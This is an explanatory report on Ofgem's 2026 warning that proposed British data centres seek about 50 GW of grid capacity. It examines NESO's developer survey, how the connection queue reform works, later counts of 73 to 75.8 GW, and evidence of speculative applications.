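# Ofgem's warning that proposed data centres could need more power than Britain's peak demand

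## What Ofgem said and how the grid connection queue works

Ofgem regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales). On 13 February 2026 it issued a call for input, *Demand Connections Reform*, on how large electricity users get grid connections. Ofgem reported that around 140 proposed data centres (buildings full of computer servers, many of them now meant for artificial intelligence) were seeking about 50 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. Electricity demand across Great Britain had peaked at 45 GW on 11 February.

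A call for input is an early request for views, and Ofgem had made no final decisions. It gave developers, network companies and other interested parties a month to comment on its options for dealing with an overlong queue of projects waiting for power. According to Ofgem's web page *Demand connections reform* (2026), 120 respondents commented. Most of the call for input's 23 pages deal with deposits, planning tests, code changes and who may build high-voltage equipment.

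In one sentence, Ofgem compared peak demand of 45 GW with 125 GW, the total for projects of every kind that held a contract to draw power but had not yet connected. Two paragraphs later it gave the 50 GW figure for data centres, which came from a voluntary survey of developers, but did not compare it with the peak. Journalists made that comparison, and it reached the headlines. Electrical Review's *Net zero could be at risk due to AI data centre demand* relayed a report in The Times and called the 50 GW striking because it exceeded the recent peak. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *AI data centre boom could push up UK electricity demand* repeated Ofgem's comparison with the whole queue.

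Ofgem's later, broader counts of data centres are higher still. Its July consultation, *Curate* (2026), gives a total of about 73 GW. *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*, which Campbell (2026) wrote for the campaign group Foxglove, quotes 75.8 GW from Ofgem's December figures.

### Power, energy and peak demand

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity flows. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour. A thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Supply has to match demand at every moment, so engineers size cables, substations and power stations for the highest rate of use, which in Britain usually comes on a winter evening. A regulator concerned about the grid therefore uses gigawatts, while estimates of a data centre's annual consumption are given in terawatt-hours.

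Data centres can draw much less power on average than their capacity. In written evidence to Parliament, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that balances Britain's electricity system, forecast 5.2 GW of data centres in 2030, using just over 20 TWh that year. Running at full capacity all year would take about 46 TWh, so the forecast implies an average draw of roughly 2.3 GW, a little under half of capacity.

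The 50 GW is the projects' total contracted capacity, which is the most they may draw under their connection contracts. Some projects will never be built, and those that are may draw less than their maximum or reach it at different times. The 45 GW is what consumers actually drew from the system on one February day. Comparing the two gives a sense of scale, but it is not a forecast that demand will double.

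### Who runs the grid

Britain has two kinds of electricity network. The transmission network carries power in bulk over long distances, at 275 and 400 kilovolts in England and Wales. Regional distribution networks then deliver it at lower voltages to homes and most businesses. A data centre can connect to either, though the largest generally need a transmission connection.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero described each body's role in a March 2026 consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*. The department makes energy policy and law. Transmission owners own the high-voltage lines, and distribution network operators own the regional ones. NESO runs the system day to day, manages the transmission queue and maintains the industry codes, which work as a shared contract among everyone who uses the network. Ofgem grants and enforces the companies'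 licences and approves or rejects changes to the codes.

Until recently, Ofgem could block code changes more easily than it could initiate them. Outside a formal review it cannot propose a code change itself, and the bigger changes that industry proposes can take years. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law that December, gave the energy secretary and Ofgem's governing authority a temporary power to change licences, codes and connection agreements directly, including the order in which projects connect. This power matters for the February plans because Ofgem wants them to cover projects that already hold contracts, so some developers may have to meet new conditions to keep an offer they accepted under the old ones.

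### From application to energisation

For years the queue ran on a first-come, first-served basis. A project's place depended on the date on which its developer accepted a connection offer, however close or far it was from construction. In April 2025 Ofgem approved a replacement with the unlovely name of TMO4+, short for Target Model Option 4+, and explained it in the *Summary Decision Document* (2025). Under the new process a data centre that wants a transmission connection goes through roughly these steps:

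1. The developer applies to NESO during an application window. The government expects about two windows a year.
2. NESO checks whether the project is "ready". For most projects this means exclusive rights over the land, plus an obligation to make enough progress towards planning permission within a set period.
3. NESO assigns the project to a gate. A project that fails the check goes to Gate 1 and gets only an indicative date and location, so its developer has to reapply later. A project that passes goes to Gate 2 and can expect a confirmed date and connection point.
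4. The transmission owner studies what equipment the connection needs and what reinforcement it requires elsewhere on the network. NESO uses the results to make the formal offer.
5. The developer accepts and posts securities, which are money or guarantees to cover network costs if it later withdraws. The connection and the data centre then go up in parallel, and the developer has to meet milestones to keep its place.
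6. At energisation the connection goes live, and the site may draw power up to its contracted capacity. Some sites take their capacity in stages, under what engineers call a ramped connection.

To connect a data centre to a distribution network, the developer applies to the local network operator. The TMO4+ gates do not apply to these projects because Ofgem left all distribution-level demand out of the reform.

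NESO also applied the new tests to projects already in the transmission queue. In *Clean energy projects to be prioritised in grid connections reform*, it told customers with signed agreements to submit evidence of readiness and warned that those who sent nothing would drop to Gate 1 automatically. It published the reordered queue in December 2025. Offers have taken longer than NESO planned. It had aimed to finish those for projects needed by 2030 early in 2026. By late August, National Grid (2026), the transmission owner in England and Wales, had sent NESO 298 offers, around 92% of the first phase. *What is Connections Reform?*, a customer page from SSEN, the distribution operator in northern Scotland and central southern England, schedules second-phase offers for mid-October 2026 to mid-March 2027.

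When Ofgem wrote in February that most of the 140 data centres were likely to receive a Gate 2 offer, many of them had not yet reached that stage. The transmission queue had been closed to new applicants since the end of June 2025. NESO consulted on updated rules for the next application window in March and April 2026, and has since sent them to Ofgem.

In July Ofgem described the cost of joining the queue as very low, because applicants have traditionally paid for little more than studies and administration. This seems slightly at odds with its remark in February that demand projects post higher upfront securities than generators do. Both statements can be true if the securities are small compared with the value of a confirmed connection. Ofgem takes this view, and sees a place in the queue as giving the developer the option, but not the obligation, to build.

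### How the demand queue tripled

Ofgem had already warned about the surge three months before the call for input, in a guidance letter of 6 November 2025, *Our response to the recent surge in demand connection applications*. The figures came from the Energy Networks Association, the trade body for the network companies. They cover contracted offers to every kind of large electricity user, including factories, hydrogen plants and transport as well as data centres.

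| Contracted demand | November 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 17 GW | 97 GW |
| Distribution | 24 GW | 29 GW |
| Total | 41 GW | 125 GW |

The June figures add up to 126 GW rather than 125 because of rounding. The UK government gives 96 GW for transmission, with growth of 460%. By either figure, transmission accounted for nearly all of the increase. Its queue grew by about 80 GW in seven months, while the distribution queue grew by 5 GW. Ofgem said the total queue had exceeded even the most ambitious forecasts of future demand.

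Ofgem says TMO4+ itself is part of the explanation. NESO and Ofgem had designed the reform mainly around power stations and batteries, whose developers had filled the queue with far more capacity than the country could use. In mid-2024 NESO asked developers how far along their projects were. Their answers suggested that a readiness test alone would still leave a queue of about 409 GW, with too much of some technologies and too little of others. NESO therefore also required generation and storage projects to be "needed", which for most meant fitting within the capacities in the Clean Power 2030 Action Plan, the government's plan to get at least 95% of Britain's electricity from clean sources by 2030.

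Demand projects did not have to pass that second test. Ofgem automatically treated them all as needed, reasoning that access to the power system is a fundamental interest of electricity consumers and supports economic growth. NESO would also have had difficulty applying the test to data centres, because the Action Plan sets capacities for technologies such as wind, solar and batteries but has nothing comparable for data centres. The government was still writing a data centre strategy in March 2026. Some respondents to Ofgem's consultation wanted even looser rules for data centres because their developers tend to acquire land late in a project. Ofgem refused and kept land rights as the threshold.

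In November 2025 Ofgem wrote that the lack of a "needed" test had "unintentionally led to excessive growth" in the demand queue. By February it had softened this to "what appears to be" excessive growth.

Later changes to the queue fit Ofgem's account fairly well. The reform moved more than 300 GW of generation and storage out of the confirmed queue. The law firm Walker Morris, in *New connections delivery pipeline explained*, put the remaining queue in December 2025 at 283 GW of generation and storage and 99 GW of transmission-connected demand. Demand had been 97 GW in June. The two demand counts may not cover exactly the same projects, but the land rights requirement seems to have been very easy for demand projects to meet. Some developers also seem to have noticed the difference in treatment. Ofgem later found that at least 9 GW of data centres in the transmission queue had switched from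 battery projects between May 2024 and August 2025.

The readiness rule is a less convincing explanation of why the surge began. Demand projects had faced no "needed" test under the old system either, and the growth was under way before Ofgem approved TMO4+ in April 2025. Ofgem also points out that investment in AI was increasing requests for large connections in many countries. The rule seems to have failed to hold back a surge that had other causes, and it probably added slightly to the surge by giving battery developers a reason to switch.

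### The three problems and Curate, Plan, Connect

Ofgem identified three problems in February. The demand queue was large, still growing, and full of projects that were probably "non-viable". Ofgem uses this term for projects unlikely ever to connect, for example because they cannot get planning permission or finance. Network companies still have to plan for these projects, which ties up capacity and gives the companies a false picture of what they need to build. Developers of weak projects also had little reason to leave the queue early.

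Ofgem's second concern was that good projects were progressing slowly. The trade association techUK described waits of up to eight years in a statement carried by WiredGov as *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). Weak projects ahead in the queue cause only some of the delay. Ofgem also blames the time it takes to build networks and power stations, so removing weak projects could free capacity on paper and still leave a developer waiting for a substation.

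The remaining problem was that nobody could move a demand project up the queue for its economic value. TMO4+ allows NESO to favour a demand project in exceptional cases, where it would help to run the system or ease a bottleneck. This made it harder for the government to keep its promise of early power to its AI Growth Zones, the sites it has chosen for large AI data centres.

Ofgem, the government and NESO grouped their answers under three headings:

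- Curate, which Ofgem leads, would clear out weak projects by demanding more evidence and more money from data centres that want to join or stay in the queue, an idea that by July had become a proposed commitment fee and a set of milestones.
- Plan, which the government leads, would let NESO and the network companies reserve or reallocate capacity for projects of strategic importance, and might later tie all data centre connections to a national strategy.
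- Connect, which the three bodies share, would get more projects onto the grid sooner, for instance by letting developers build their own high-voltage equipment or accept a connection that the network can restrict at certain times.

Ofgem intends to deal with data centres first, and with other kinds of demand in a second phase if the evidence supports it. It intends to cover distribution as well as transmission, because tougher rules on one network could push applicants towards the other. It has left room for less strict planning of data centre demand if Curate and Connect work. The UK government wants the Curate measures in force before NESO reopens the transmission queue, because it expects another spike in data centre applications if they are not.

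## The developer survey behind the 50 GW figure

NESO had to ask developers how many data centres were in the queue because it had no list of them. An industry code requires it to keep a public register of power stations with transmission connections, but not of sites that draw power. Replying to an information request on 18 March, NESO (2026) wrote that its demand data sat in various sources, which staff would have to search, check and combine by hand. Data centres are especially hard to find because NESO records applications to change an existing connection only as "Demand" or "Generation & Demand". Five days later, NESO (2026) told another enquirer that someone would have to read the technical appendices of more than 300 applications to learn which ones involved data centres.

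Even the total is uncertain. NESO's reordered queue contains 99 GW of transmission-connected demand, but the letter of 18 March gave about 20 GW under nearly the same name. NESO warned that this figure could change substantially once staff had sorted the projects into categories.

### Who answered

According to *Demand Queue Call for Input (CFI)* (2025), NESO began contacting larger users with agreements to draw power directly from the transmission network on 6 November 2025. It also contacted holders of generation agreements that include some demand on the same site. Replying was voluntary, and customers had until 5 December to describe each project's connection status, timetable, finances and maturity.

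NESO asked for a separate form for every project, so a developer that had applied at four sites in the hope of building at one would appear four times. Ofgem has since described developers who keep several sites as a hedge against problems with land, planning or the grid, and some who need to sell only one or two of their sites to make a sufficient return. For these developers, the survey total could be an accurate count of requests and still far exceed what anyone meant to build.

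The results came out in March 2026 as a short set of slides, NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026). NESO received 243 responses and could match 229 of them to its own records. Together they came to 92,947 MW:

| Technology | Project phases | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 152 | 50,802 |
| Energy storage | 71 | 20,997 |
| Electrolysers (which make hydrogen from water) | 29 | 15,357 |
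| Ports | 5 | 3,328 |
| Carbon capture | 4 | 1,078 |
| Industry, airports, vehicle charging, offshore oil and gas | 18 | 1,385 |
| Total | 279 | 92,947 |

Data centres made up 55% of this capacity. Their share of the demand queue is higher, because NESO treats storage separately from demand when it orders the queue. Without storage, they account for 71% of 72 GW.

That 72 GW also gives a rough idea of how many developers replied. The transmission demand queue stood at 97 GW in June 2025, so the survey may have reached about three quarters of it by capacity. This is a loose comparison because some of the 72 GW may belong to generation agreements, which the queue total leaves out. NESO's slides do not give the number of customers it contacted, so they can't be used to calculate a proper response rate.

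A "phase" is a part of a project with its own connection date, so 152 phases means fewer than 152 data centres. NESO's chart of answers about finance shows 148 data centres. Ofgem's "around 140" probably comes from the 229 matched responses, which Ofgem gave as the total. Removing the 14 unmatched responses from the 243 would leave between 134 and 148 data centres. But the 50 GW figure is very close to the capacity for all respondents, so Ofgem may have combined a count of matched projects with a capacity that includes unmatched ones.

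### Financial commitments

NESO asked whether each project had received a "Financial Commitment with FID Evidence". FID stands for final investment decision, the point at which investors commit the money to build. The first two rows below are NESO's figures, and the third is the difference between them.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 94 (27,726 MW) | 149 (64,274 MW) |
| Data centres | 71 (21,598 MW) | 77 (29,590 MW) |
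| Everyone else | 23 (6,128 MW) | 72 (34,684 MW) |

On these figures, 48% of the data centres reported a commitment, and they accounted for 42% of the data centre capacity. Those without a commitment were larger on average, at 384 MW against 304 MW. Only 24% of other kinds of project reported one, so data centres looked much further along.

NESO's written commentary on the same slide contradicts the chart. NESO wrote that "a significant majority of projects" had reached financial commitment and that these projects represented most of the capacity. The chart shows that only 39% of projects had done so, accounting for 30% of the capacity.

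One possible explanation is that somebody swapped the "yes" and "no" labels. This can't have happened only in the chart for all respondents, because data centres without a commitment would then total 29,590 MW, more than the 27,726 MW for all technologies combined. Either both charts are right or both have the labels reversed.

The charts are probably right. If the labels on both were reversed, 72 of the 95 projects that were not data centres would have had a financial commitment. That seems unlikely, because NESO also reported that most respondents had no planning permission, and investors rarely commit the full cost of a building that may not get it. Ofgem, which had seen the results by February, also gave the number of data centres with FID as 71, but it may have taken that figure from the same table that NESO used for the chart. Reversing the labels would raise the share of data centres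 reporting a commitment only from 48% to 52%, but it would raise the capacity of those data centres from 21.6 GW to 29.6 GW.

The law firm Foot Anstey wrote in *How the Demand Connections' reform will impact data centre development* that just over half of the data centres had achieved FID. This is slightly too high. NESO's chart shows 71 of 148, which is just under half, although 71 is just over half of Ofgem's rounded total of 140.

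### More investors than customers

Developers of only 32% of data centre projects, about 48 in total, told NESO that they had secured an off-taker, the customer that will use or rent the computing capacity. Since 71 projects had a financial commitment, at least about 23 had a financial commitment but no customer. The number could be much higher, because NESO did not publish how many projects had both.

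This seems odd at first, because a data centre is expensive and an investor would normally want to know who will pay for it.

Some of the gap may come from companies that plan to use the data centres themselves. Hyperscalers, the very large technology companies that run cloud services, build some of their own data centres and have no outside customer to report. NESO's more detailed breakdown of the answers has separate categories for projects where the developer or operator is the off-taker and for those where the question did not apply. It is unclear whether these projects count towards the 32%. If about two dozen of them answered "no", they could account for the entire minimum gap.

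Co-location firms, which run data centres and lease the capacity to others, may also partly explain the low number of reported customers. According to Ofgem, they differ on whether to find a customer before they start developing a site. A firm with a strong balance sheet might reasonably build first and let the space later. Confidentiality could also have reduced the number. In Ofgem's *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026), a few respondents said that large commercial deals are often secret and that disclosing them could breach a contract.

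These explanations take the 71 financial commitments at face value, which seems generous. NESO's question combined financial commitments with final investment decisions, and the slides don't define either. Developers have very different ideas of what counts. When Ofgem asked in February what evidence of backing it should accept, suggestions ranged from binding investor letters and board approvals to letters of credit and non-binding expressions of interest. Some respondents pointed out that full evidence of a final investment decision might not exist until a late stage.

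The survey's timing is another reason for doubt. Developers told Ofgem that investors and customers want a firm grid connection date before they commit. Some called this a circular dependency, because a developer may need backing to get a date in the first place. NESO's survey closed on 5 December 2025, three days before NESO published the reordered queue. Respondents had connection dates under their old agreements, but NESO was about to revise many of them. Any developer that had truly taken a final investment decision by then had done so without the certainty that many others said they needed.

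Ofgem uses an average construction cost of £9.5 million per MW, so the 21,598 MW with a reported commitment would cost about £205 billion, or around 7% of the UK's annual GDP. Investors are very unlikely to have irrevocably committed this much to 71 British projects by December 2025. Some developers probably answered yes because they had funding for a first phase, or for land and design work, or a letter from a parent company. It is safer to treat the 71 as the number of developers who said they had some kind of financial backing, though in February Ofgem took it as evidence of "a significant volume of mature data centre projects".

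### Planning permission and flexible connections

NESO published the planning answers for all technologies combined, so they cannot be compared directly with the data centres' answers on finance. Most projects had neither full nor outline planning permission, though a "notable proportion" had applied for it or received it. Outline permission approves a development in principle and leaves design details for later.

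A project without permission is not necessarily a weak one. Respondents told Ofgem that applying for full permission means fixing a design early, when parts of it still depend on the grid offer and on what the eventual customer wants. Full permission typically lapses after three years and outline permission after five. The projects in NESO's survey mostly had connection dates from 2027 to 2035, so a developer with a date in the 2030s might sensibly wait to apply. But that developer would be unlikely to have made a final investment decision, which is another reason to doubt that all the reported commitments were final investment decisions.

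Respondents agreed much more on flexibility, with 81% telling NESO they would consider a different kind of connection if it got them power sooner. This is not surprising, because around 40% of projects were under very strong pressure to connect before 2030.

The 81% figure covers arrangements that would affect a data centre quite differently. A site with a phased (or ramped) connection can use each stage of its capacity without restriction. With a non-firm connection, the network company may limit the site's power, possibly when the data centre's customers most want it. Ofgem noted that developers were particularly interested in phased connections. Saying yes did not commit respondents to any terms, and some told NESO that their answer would depend on the offer. The result is good evidence that developers are impatient to connect, but much weaker evidence that they would accept interruptions,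 which later trials have tested more directly.

### Which way the errors push

The 50 GW figure understates the total capacity that data centres had requested, because some transmission customers did not reply and NESO did not survey the 29 GW distribution queue. Ofgem later used records from both networks and counted about 315 data centre projects, more than twice as many as in the survey.

The missing replies may also make the queue look better prepared than it was, because a developer that has lost interest in a site has little reason to fill in a voluntary form about it. If those developers replied less often, the true shares of projects with money and with customers were lower than the survey's 48% and 32%.

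However, the 50 GW may include capacity that should not be counted. About 16 GW of the responses lacked enough data for NESO to link them to a project record, and the slides do not show how much of this came from data centres. If all of it did, the data centre capacity that NESO could trace would fall to about 35 GW, below the 45 GW peak. Unmatched projects may still be real, especially since NESO's own records are scattered. The 16 GW also seems oddly high for the 14 unmatched responses, as it would average more than 1.1 GW each, three times the survey average. Some of it may belong to responses that NESO could partly match but could not place on a map.

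Developers also knew that their answers might affect how the rules treated them. On the day the survey opened, Ofgem announced a review of the conditions for entering and staying in the queue. It saw merit in assessing a financial commitment regime like the one it was then considering for generators, and said NESO's findings would inform the case for change. NESO told customers that responding would ensure their project's "readiness and viability are correctly reflected" and could help identify ways to speed up viable connections.

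In that position, a developer with a doubtful project had good reason to call it well funded and urgent. It had less room to exaggerate the capacity, which its connection contract already fixed. The incentive therefore makes the 71 financial commitments more doubtful than the 50 GW. NESO seems to have recognised that developers might worry about how it would use their answers. In the *Demand Information Request Notice (IRN)* for the compulsory survey that followed in March, it promised not to use the information to disadvantage any individual project.

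### How officials used the figures

NESO ended its slides with a warning that the findings were indicative and represented "developer intent, not confirmed deliverability". It wrote that it would need to check the findings against its connection data before forming policy conclusions. By then, Ofgem had already published the numbers in February as initial findings, without a comparable warning beside them. The UK government had also cited about 140 data centres and 50 GW "at transmission alone" on 11 March, in its case for changing who gets grid capacity first.

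Ministers repeated the warning when asked in a parliamentary question how many of the 140 projects were in Scotland. The answer was 19, or about one in seven. In *Energy* (2026), a written reply of 27 March, the energy minister Michael Shanks said the projects had "self-reported their presence in the pipeline for connections". He added that the responses were voluntary and did not confirm that anyone could deliver the projects.

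The government used the survey to support two claims, and it supports one much better than the other. The first was that data centres had driven the growth of the transmission queue. A single survey cannot measure growth, but earlier queue totals allow a rough estimate, assuming that the projects in the survey also count towards the queue. Even if data centres had made up all 17 GW of the transmission demand queue in November 2024, at least 33 GW of the 50 GW must have arrived later. Removing all 16 GW of unlinked capacity would still leave about 18 GW of new data centres. Data centres therefore account for between a fifth and most of the queue's 80 GW growth, with the higher end more likely.

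The government also claimed that speculative activity was materially inflating the queue. It based this on how fast the queue had grown. The claim may well be right, but the survey adds little evidence for it. Most data centres had no customer, which could mean that many developers were hoping to sell a site with a grid connection and never build on it, or that serious developers were waiting for a connection date to show their customers, as many told NESO they were. The published answers don't separate the two groups. They also don't include how much power the sites expect to draw once they open, so even complete and honest replies could not have turned the 50 GW of requested capacity into a forecast of demand.

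## Queue records and the signs of speculative applications

After a voluntary survey, NESO used its statutory powers to ask what was in the demand queue. On 11 March 2026 it began sending out an Information Request Notice with a deadline of 13 April. According to NESO's *Demand Information Request Notice*, the request went to the same groups as the survey and required complete and accurate answers. It also asked for more detail on each project's readiness, plans and delivery risks.

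Making the survey compulsory addresses developers who ignored the first one, but does less about those who describe a doubtful project as sound. Ofgem could check some answers against Companies House, the public register of British companies. The regional distribution operators asked their own customers similar questions in a voluntary survey in March, and NESO combined the answers. Ofgem also had totals for data centres in the distribution queues from the Energy Networks Association, so it did not rely entirely on survey replies.

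In its July consultation, Ofgem used this information to count about 315 data centre projects with a total contracted capacity of about 73 GW. The smallest had asked for 1 MW and the largest for 1,500 MW.

| Contracted capacity of project | Projects | Total (MW) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 | 0.1% |
| 10 to 50 MW | 47 | 1,370 | 1.9% |
| 50 to 100 MW | 51 | 3,492 | 4.8% |
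| 100 to 500 MW | 166 | 36,632 | 50.2% |
| 500 MW or more | 40 | 31,408 | 43.0% |
| Total | 315 | 72,978 | 100% |

The total depends heavily on a few dozen very large projects. Without the 40 largest, the data centre queue would be under 42 GW, less than Britain's peak demand. The 58 smallest projects make up only 2% of the capacity.

Britain also has almost no experience of building data centres this large. The queue contains 206 projects of 100 MW or more, but Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, found only one operating data centre above that size, Vantage's campus near Cardiff. Alexander's figures cover computing equipment but not cooling, so a few more sites might pass 100 MW on Ofgem's measure.

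### Why the count rose

The new count of 73 GW includes distribution projects and non-respondents missing from the survey's 50 GW, and the transmission queue was closed during the few months between the two counts. The increase therefore does not mean that developers asked for another 23 GW in that time.

The sizes of the extra projects fit this explanation, because smaller sites are more likely to connect to a distribution network. Ofgem counted about 167 more projects than the 148 data centres in NESO's survey, and the extra projects average roughly 130 MW each, compared with more than 340 MW for those in the survey. Ofgem's size table doesn't separate transmission from distribution projects, so how much of the increase came from each is unclear. Some of the increase may be real growth, because developers could still apply to distribution operators.

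Ofgem presents the 73 GW as part of the 125 GW demand queue, which would make data centres 58% of the queue. That share is approximate because the 125 GW figure dates from June 2025 and Ofgem collected much of the data centre information in spring 2026.

Ofgem published a new count on 7 December 2026, which Campbell quotes as 75.8 GW across 373 projects. That is 58 more projects than in July but only about 3 GW more capacity, or around 50 MW for each extra project. Ofgem had probably found more small sites, or small developers had joined the distribution queue, though some large projects could also have joined while others left. Ofgem calls this the "identified" data centre queue, so the count may be incomplete.

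The December analysis also gives 8.2 GW as the capacity due to connect by 2030, which is only 11% of the queue but still large by British standards. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), reports that existing UK capacity is about 2 GW and that the government estimates the country will need around 6 GW by 2030. The 8.2 GW figure is much more useful than the 75.8 GW total for assessing pressure on the grid this decade.

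Ofgem gave a third figure in the press release issued with the July consultation, saying that data centres accounted for "at least 80GWs" of the rise in demand applications. Further down, the release gives a figure of around 73 GW. News reports used the higher figure, including *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem 'speculative' data centers* (Bambridge, 2026) in E&E News.

Ofgem did not explain the difference. The transmission queue for all kinds of demand grew by 80 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, so someone may have attributed all of that growth to data centres. The 80 GW figure is higher than both of Ofgem's detailed counts and is best ignored.

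### Who is applying, and why they might not build

Better records make the size of the queue clearer, but they do not reveal what developers intend to do. To explain why so many have applied, Ofgem describes five broad types of developer:

- Hyperscalers may build a data centre from scratch, buy a site that someone else has prepared, or rent space.
- Co-location providers, which lease capacity to others, may also build from scratch or buy a prepared site.
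- Energy and infrastructure developers come from neighbouring industries. They look for a hyperscaler or co-location provider with which to develop a site.
- Powered land developers secure land, planning permission and a grid connection, then typically sell the package to someone who will finish the project.
- Independent landowners try to do the same with land they already own or control, often with the help of an advisory firm.

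Powered land developers and landowners can make money without running a data centre. Ofgem says land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Because applying is cheap, even a small chance of selling the site can justify an application.

Developers who hold several sites can greatly inflate the queue. Suppose a developer applies for 200 MW at each of five sites and needs to sell only one to make a good return. The queue then contains 1,000 MW for a plan that may lead to only 200 MW of demand. Each extra application also makes grid capacity scarcer, which raises the value of sites that already have a connection and gives other landowners a reason to apply.

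The same behaviour could come from developers who intend to build. IET's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections* traces speculative booking to the old first-come, first-served rules and very long waits. A company that urgently needs one data centre but doesn't know which of three places will get power first has good reason to apply in all three. Although this company has real demand for computing, Ofgem's proposed remedies would treat its spare applications much like a land trader's.

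Ofgem's account of these incentives is convincing, and it draws on discussions with the industry as well as project data. But Ofgem does not break down the 315 projects by type of developer, or say how many sites a typical developer holds or how much a connection adds to the price of land. Land trading is a minor problem if hyperscalers and co-location firms hold most of the capacity, but if landowners hold most of it, much of the queue is for sale and has few possible buyers.

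### Batteries that became data centres

The switch from batteries to data centres is one of the few signs of opportunism that Ofgem has quantified. At least 9 GW switched, equivalent to about 12% of the 73 GW.

The words "at least" seem right, because NESO (2026) told an enquirer that it does not centrally record such changes. Ofgem may therefore have missed some, especially where a developer kept the battery and added a data centre beside it.

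Data centres still face no "needed" test, and Ofgem says several stakeholders expect more developers of batteries and other technologies to do the same when NESO next opens the queue.

The switches show that some developers secured a connection first and decided what to do with it later. This doesn't prove that their projects are speculative. A battery developer already has land and a place in the queue, which a data centre company might want to buy, and energy developers looking for such partners are one of Ofgem's five types. It would be useful to know how much of the 9 GW has since found a customer.

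### The £693 billion building cost

Ofgem also considered whether anyone could pay for the whole queue. At an average of £9.5 million per MW, building all 73 GW would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's GDP in 2025. For comparison, Ofgem cites a Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend around $650 billion (roughly £480 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates) on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

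These comparisons set a total cost against annual figures. Developers would spend the £693 billion over many years, since the projects in NESO's survey had connection dates as late as 2035. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to £69 billion a year, or a little over 2% of GDP. This would still be a very large amount for one industry in one country, about a seventh of what the four companies were expected to spend worldwide in 2026.

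The calculation also assumes that developers will build every megawatt they have requested. Some will have asked for more than they need, to leave room for expansion. The £693 billion figure would then be too high even if nobody cancelled a project.

The cost makes it very unlikely that developers will build the whole queue, but it doesn't show how much they will build. Ofgem's figures are consistent with investors funding either 10 GW or 30 GW.

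### Nobody has published a speculative share

Ofgem has records of the number and capacity of projects in the queue, and of at least some of the switches from batteries. It infers from these records, the incentives and what the industry has told it that the queue contains "a material volume of non-viable and speculative projects", but it does not give a percentage. In the press release, it said only that it was concerned that a significant number of projects might not go ahead.

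Ofgem has not shown that speculative applications make up a larger share of the data centre queue than of other sectors' queues. It argues that even if the share were smaller, the effects would still be considerable because the data centre queue is so large, and it adds that there is no evidence that the share is smaller. The size of the queue is a good reason to start with data centres, but it does not show how many of their applications are speculative.

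Speculative projects are hard to identify partly because of how Ofgem defines them. It calls a project speculative if it has no credible end user, or if its developer does not appear to have a credible intention and ability to finish it. A form can't establish a developer's intention, and Ofgem acknowledges that a project's viability can change. For example, a site with no customer might find one a few months later.

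Ofgem could still publish some useful approximations. The compulsory survey should show how much capacity has neither a customer nor finance, and company records could show how many projects belong to the same owner. Company accounts would need careful reading, though, because developers often set up a separate company for each site, so a shell company with almost no money could belong to either a hopeful landowner or one of the largest firms in the world.

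### What happened to the generation queue

NESO has already cut one overfull queue, for power stations and batteries. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), from a trade newsletter, uses NESO's figures to show a fall from more than 700 GW to 283 GW. The 283 GW covers only generation and storage, but the 700 GW may also include the roughly 99 GW of demand. Generation and storage fell by a little over half if it does, and by about 60% if it doesn't. The smaller cut fits better with the just over 300 GW that the reform moved out of the confirmed queue.

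According to NESO's data, most of the capacity that lost a fixed date belonged to developers who had opted out of a firm offer. This suggests that many developers will give up a firm place once they have to prove something to keep it.

A similar cut would reduce the 73 GW of data centres to about 30 to 34 GW. There are several reasons not to use this as a forecast.

The "needed" test matters most, and data centres do not face it. NESO expected readiness alone to leave about 409 GW, so the "needed" test may explain roughly 126 GW of the reduction. Some developers who opted out probably did so because they expected to fail it. Ofgem's proposed fee would instead make it expensive to hold a place in the queue and then leave.

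Any weak data centre projects still in the transmission queue have already passed the readiness test, so NESO can't rely on that test to remove them.

The reduction also does not measure how much of the generation queue was speculative. A well-funded solar farm could lose its place because the plan already had enough solar power in its region, and a developer that opted out could still apply again.

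The reform has had mixed results for the projects that stayed. Ofgem says it has brought forward about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, and expects a similar effect for demand. But Anthony at GridteamAI cites a February Ofgem report on 340 projects that had been promised protection for their connection dates. Of these projects, which were the furthest along, 210 were going to have the date or the connection point changed.

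### What planning records show

Planning applications offer a separate check on the queue, because developers have to spend money on designs and surveys before they submit one. A search of more than 300 local authority databases in England and Wales found over 60 applications for new data centres in 2025, up 63% on 2024, according to City AM's *Data centre planning applications rocketed more than 60 per cent in 2025*. The search left out extensions and data centres within larger developments.

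Several journalists and researchers have tried to add up the capacity of planned projects. Their methods differ a good deal:

- Computer Weekly's *Data dive* used planning applications collected by Barbour ABI, a construction data company. Applicants don't have to label a building as a data centre or state its power, so Computer Weekly estimated many capacities from floor area and warned that its figures were probably too low.
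- The National's *Methane-powered AI* (2026) used a Barbour ABI list of 120 projects in planning or under construction. It found capacities for 68 of them and estimated that they would use 63 TWh a year, assuming that they ran at 60% of capacity.
- CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), from the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, used Baxtel, a commercial database of data centres. It counted projects that were under construction, had permission or had merely been announced.
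- Alexander compiled a dataset for Watershed Investigations from trade directories, industry databases, government data and company websites.
- SourceMaterial and Investigate Europe, two investigative journalism organisations, worked with partners on a database covering 32 countries. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Revealed*, list its sources as commercial data, operators' declarations, national databases, planning documents and satellite images.

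Business Quarter's *Data centre growth tests electricity infrastructure* (2026) reports the British results of the SourceMaterial and Investigate Europe project. About 140 proposed data centres would use 153 TWh a year if developers built all of them. Ofgem's February document also gives a figure of "around 140", but the match seems to be a coincidence, since Ofgem's number came from NESO's confidential survey.

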